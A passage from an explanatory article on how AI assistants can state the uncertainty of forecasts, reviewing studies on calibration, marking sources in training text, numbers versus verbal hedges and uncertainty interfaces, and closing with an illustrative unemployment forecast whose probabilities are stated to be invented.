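The method can also overstate the certainty of forecasts. A model that gives a coin a 70% chance of landing heads will predict heads every time. Because its answers are consistent, the table would have it say, "It is certain that the coin will land heads." To avoid this, developers would have to sample the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions, an approach the study didn't test. They would also need a different table, because this one uses "impossible" for everything up to 10% and "certain" for everything above 90%.

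### Marking who said what in the training text

These methods leave the model's original training text unchanged, with reports, forecasts and stories all written in similar prose. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose changing the text itself. A program would convert most of it into records of claims, each with its source and date. Only items such as direct measurements, completed calculations and proofs would enter the data as plain facts. The model would then estimate the probability of other plain statements, including ones about the future.

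Under this proposal, the memo's line about 10.2% unemployment would become a record that Citrini Research published the sentence in February 2026. The model could explain that record in several ways, including that the text was fiction. "US unemployment will exceed 10% before July 2028" would be a separate statement with its own probability. The program wouldn't need to identify which of the memo's sentences were invented, because it would treat them all as claims.

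Bengio and colleagues' main result is a proof that, under certain assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous models are, training is unlikely to produce a model that causes serious harm. They also argue that the model would tend to give calibrated and cautious predictions. They specify what the conversion program must achieve but don't provide a finished one, and they report no experiment with a model trained this way. Researchers could start by training two small models on the same documents, with the markings included for only one of them, and counting how often each model's answers present a scenario's figures as facts.

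Turtel and colleagues already use a simpler version of the idea. Their prompt tells the model to accept established facts in the news summaries but to treat predictions and expert opinions "as evidence to weigh, not ground truth". All their models received this instruction, so the study doesn't show whether it helps.

### Numbers, words and interfaces

Eikema and colleagues also trained a version of their method that produces a number instead of a hedge. It scored 0.81, while the hedging version scored 0.78. Part of this small gap may come from the measurement, because another model judged how confident each hedge sounded. In Tao and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 mini, numbers also separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as hedges did.

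Models can lose information when they turn a number into a word. In one version of their experiment, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave the models the exact probability instead of a list of estimates. The models became less sensitive to whether the subject was floods or restaurants, but still chose poorly calibrated words. A developer could instead have the model produce the number and an ordinary program look up the matching word. Nobody seems to have tested a word and a number together in assistants' forecasts, so the best evidence for combining them still comes from the experiments with climate reports.

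It is unclear where warnings should go in a long answer. In a preliminary study for *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 participants read long answers about people, historical events and science, and marked whatever seemed uncertain. They doubted single dates, whole paragraphs and relations between sentences. For example, one participant noticed that an answer gave 1054 as the year something was observed but 1968 as the year it was first detected. Participants also found it hard to decide how much text to mark.

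The researchers then built U-Lens, an interface that collects doubtful passages, ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests what to do about it. Eighteen people each tested both U-Lens and a simpler interface that showed only confidence cues, with a limited budget for checking claims. With U-Lens, they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and reported a lower workload.

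The test was small, and because it compared whole interfaces, it doesn't show which feature helped. It also used factual texts, where readers can look up doubtful claims. Readers can't look up whether unemployment will pass 10% in 2028, but an interface could direct them to the parts of a forecast they can check, such as the current rate and the assumptions.

### One answer to the unemployment question

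The following answer to "Will US unemployment exceed 10% before July 2028?" applies both these findings and those on readers. The probabilities are invented, as before.

> There is about a 3% chance (very unlikely) that US unemployment will exceed 10% before July 2028. I count this as happening if the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first release shows a seasonally adjusted rate of 10.1% or more, for everyone aged 16 and over, in any month from December 2026 to June 2028. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026. Since monthly figures began in 1948, it has passed 10% in only two periods, 1982–83 and 2020, so my estimate is based on few cases. In January 2026, the Congressional Budget Office projected an average of 4.5% for the last quarter of 2027, but a central estimate doesn't show how likely a crisis is. The rest of this answer is an invented scenario, not a forecast, in which US commercial property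 prices fall by at least 30% during 2027. There is about a 4% chance of such a fall, and if it happens, the chance of unemployment above 10% rises to about 15%. In the scenario, banks take heavy losses and lend less, firms that cannot refinance close, and unemployment passes 10% in spring 2028.

The answer puts the number next to "very unlikely" because this helped readers of climate reports in many languages get closer to the intended meaning. The criteria come next because people in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment accepted fewer wrong moves when the message stated exactly what the AI had understood. Both findings come from other kinds of text, but these two choices are the best supported in the answer.

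The unemployment rate has no hedge because hedging correct medical answers made participants in Kim and colleagues' study less accurate. It has a date because journalists found outdated facts in assistants' answers, though nobody has tested whether dates help readers notice such errors. "Based on few cases" replaces "I'm not sure" because the latter seemed to make people doubt the whole system. No experiment has compared the two phrases in a forecast.

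The forecast comes before the scenario because imagining an event can make it seem more likely, although the experiments on imagination didn't vary the order of a forecast and a scenario. The scenario is short because, in an experiment with exam questions, longer explanations raised readers' trust without helping them recognize right answers. A longer scenario might still help someone plan for a crash.

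The scenario's title, the name taken from its main assumption and the repeated "would" are all untested. They are based on Kent's experience with tables that became separated from their warnings, and on headlines that dropped the Citrini memo's label. Because "would" is part of each sentence about the crash, it should be lost less often than a label when text is copied, but a headline writer can still change it to "will".

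Nobody has tested the complete answer either. It contains seven different percentages about the future or the criteria, and some readers may remember the 15% and forget its condition. A test should therefore include a version with only the first paragraph. If its readers estimate the risk and make decisions just as well, an assistant could leave out the scenario unless someone asks for it.
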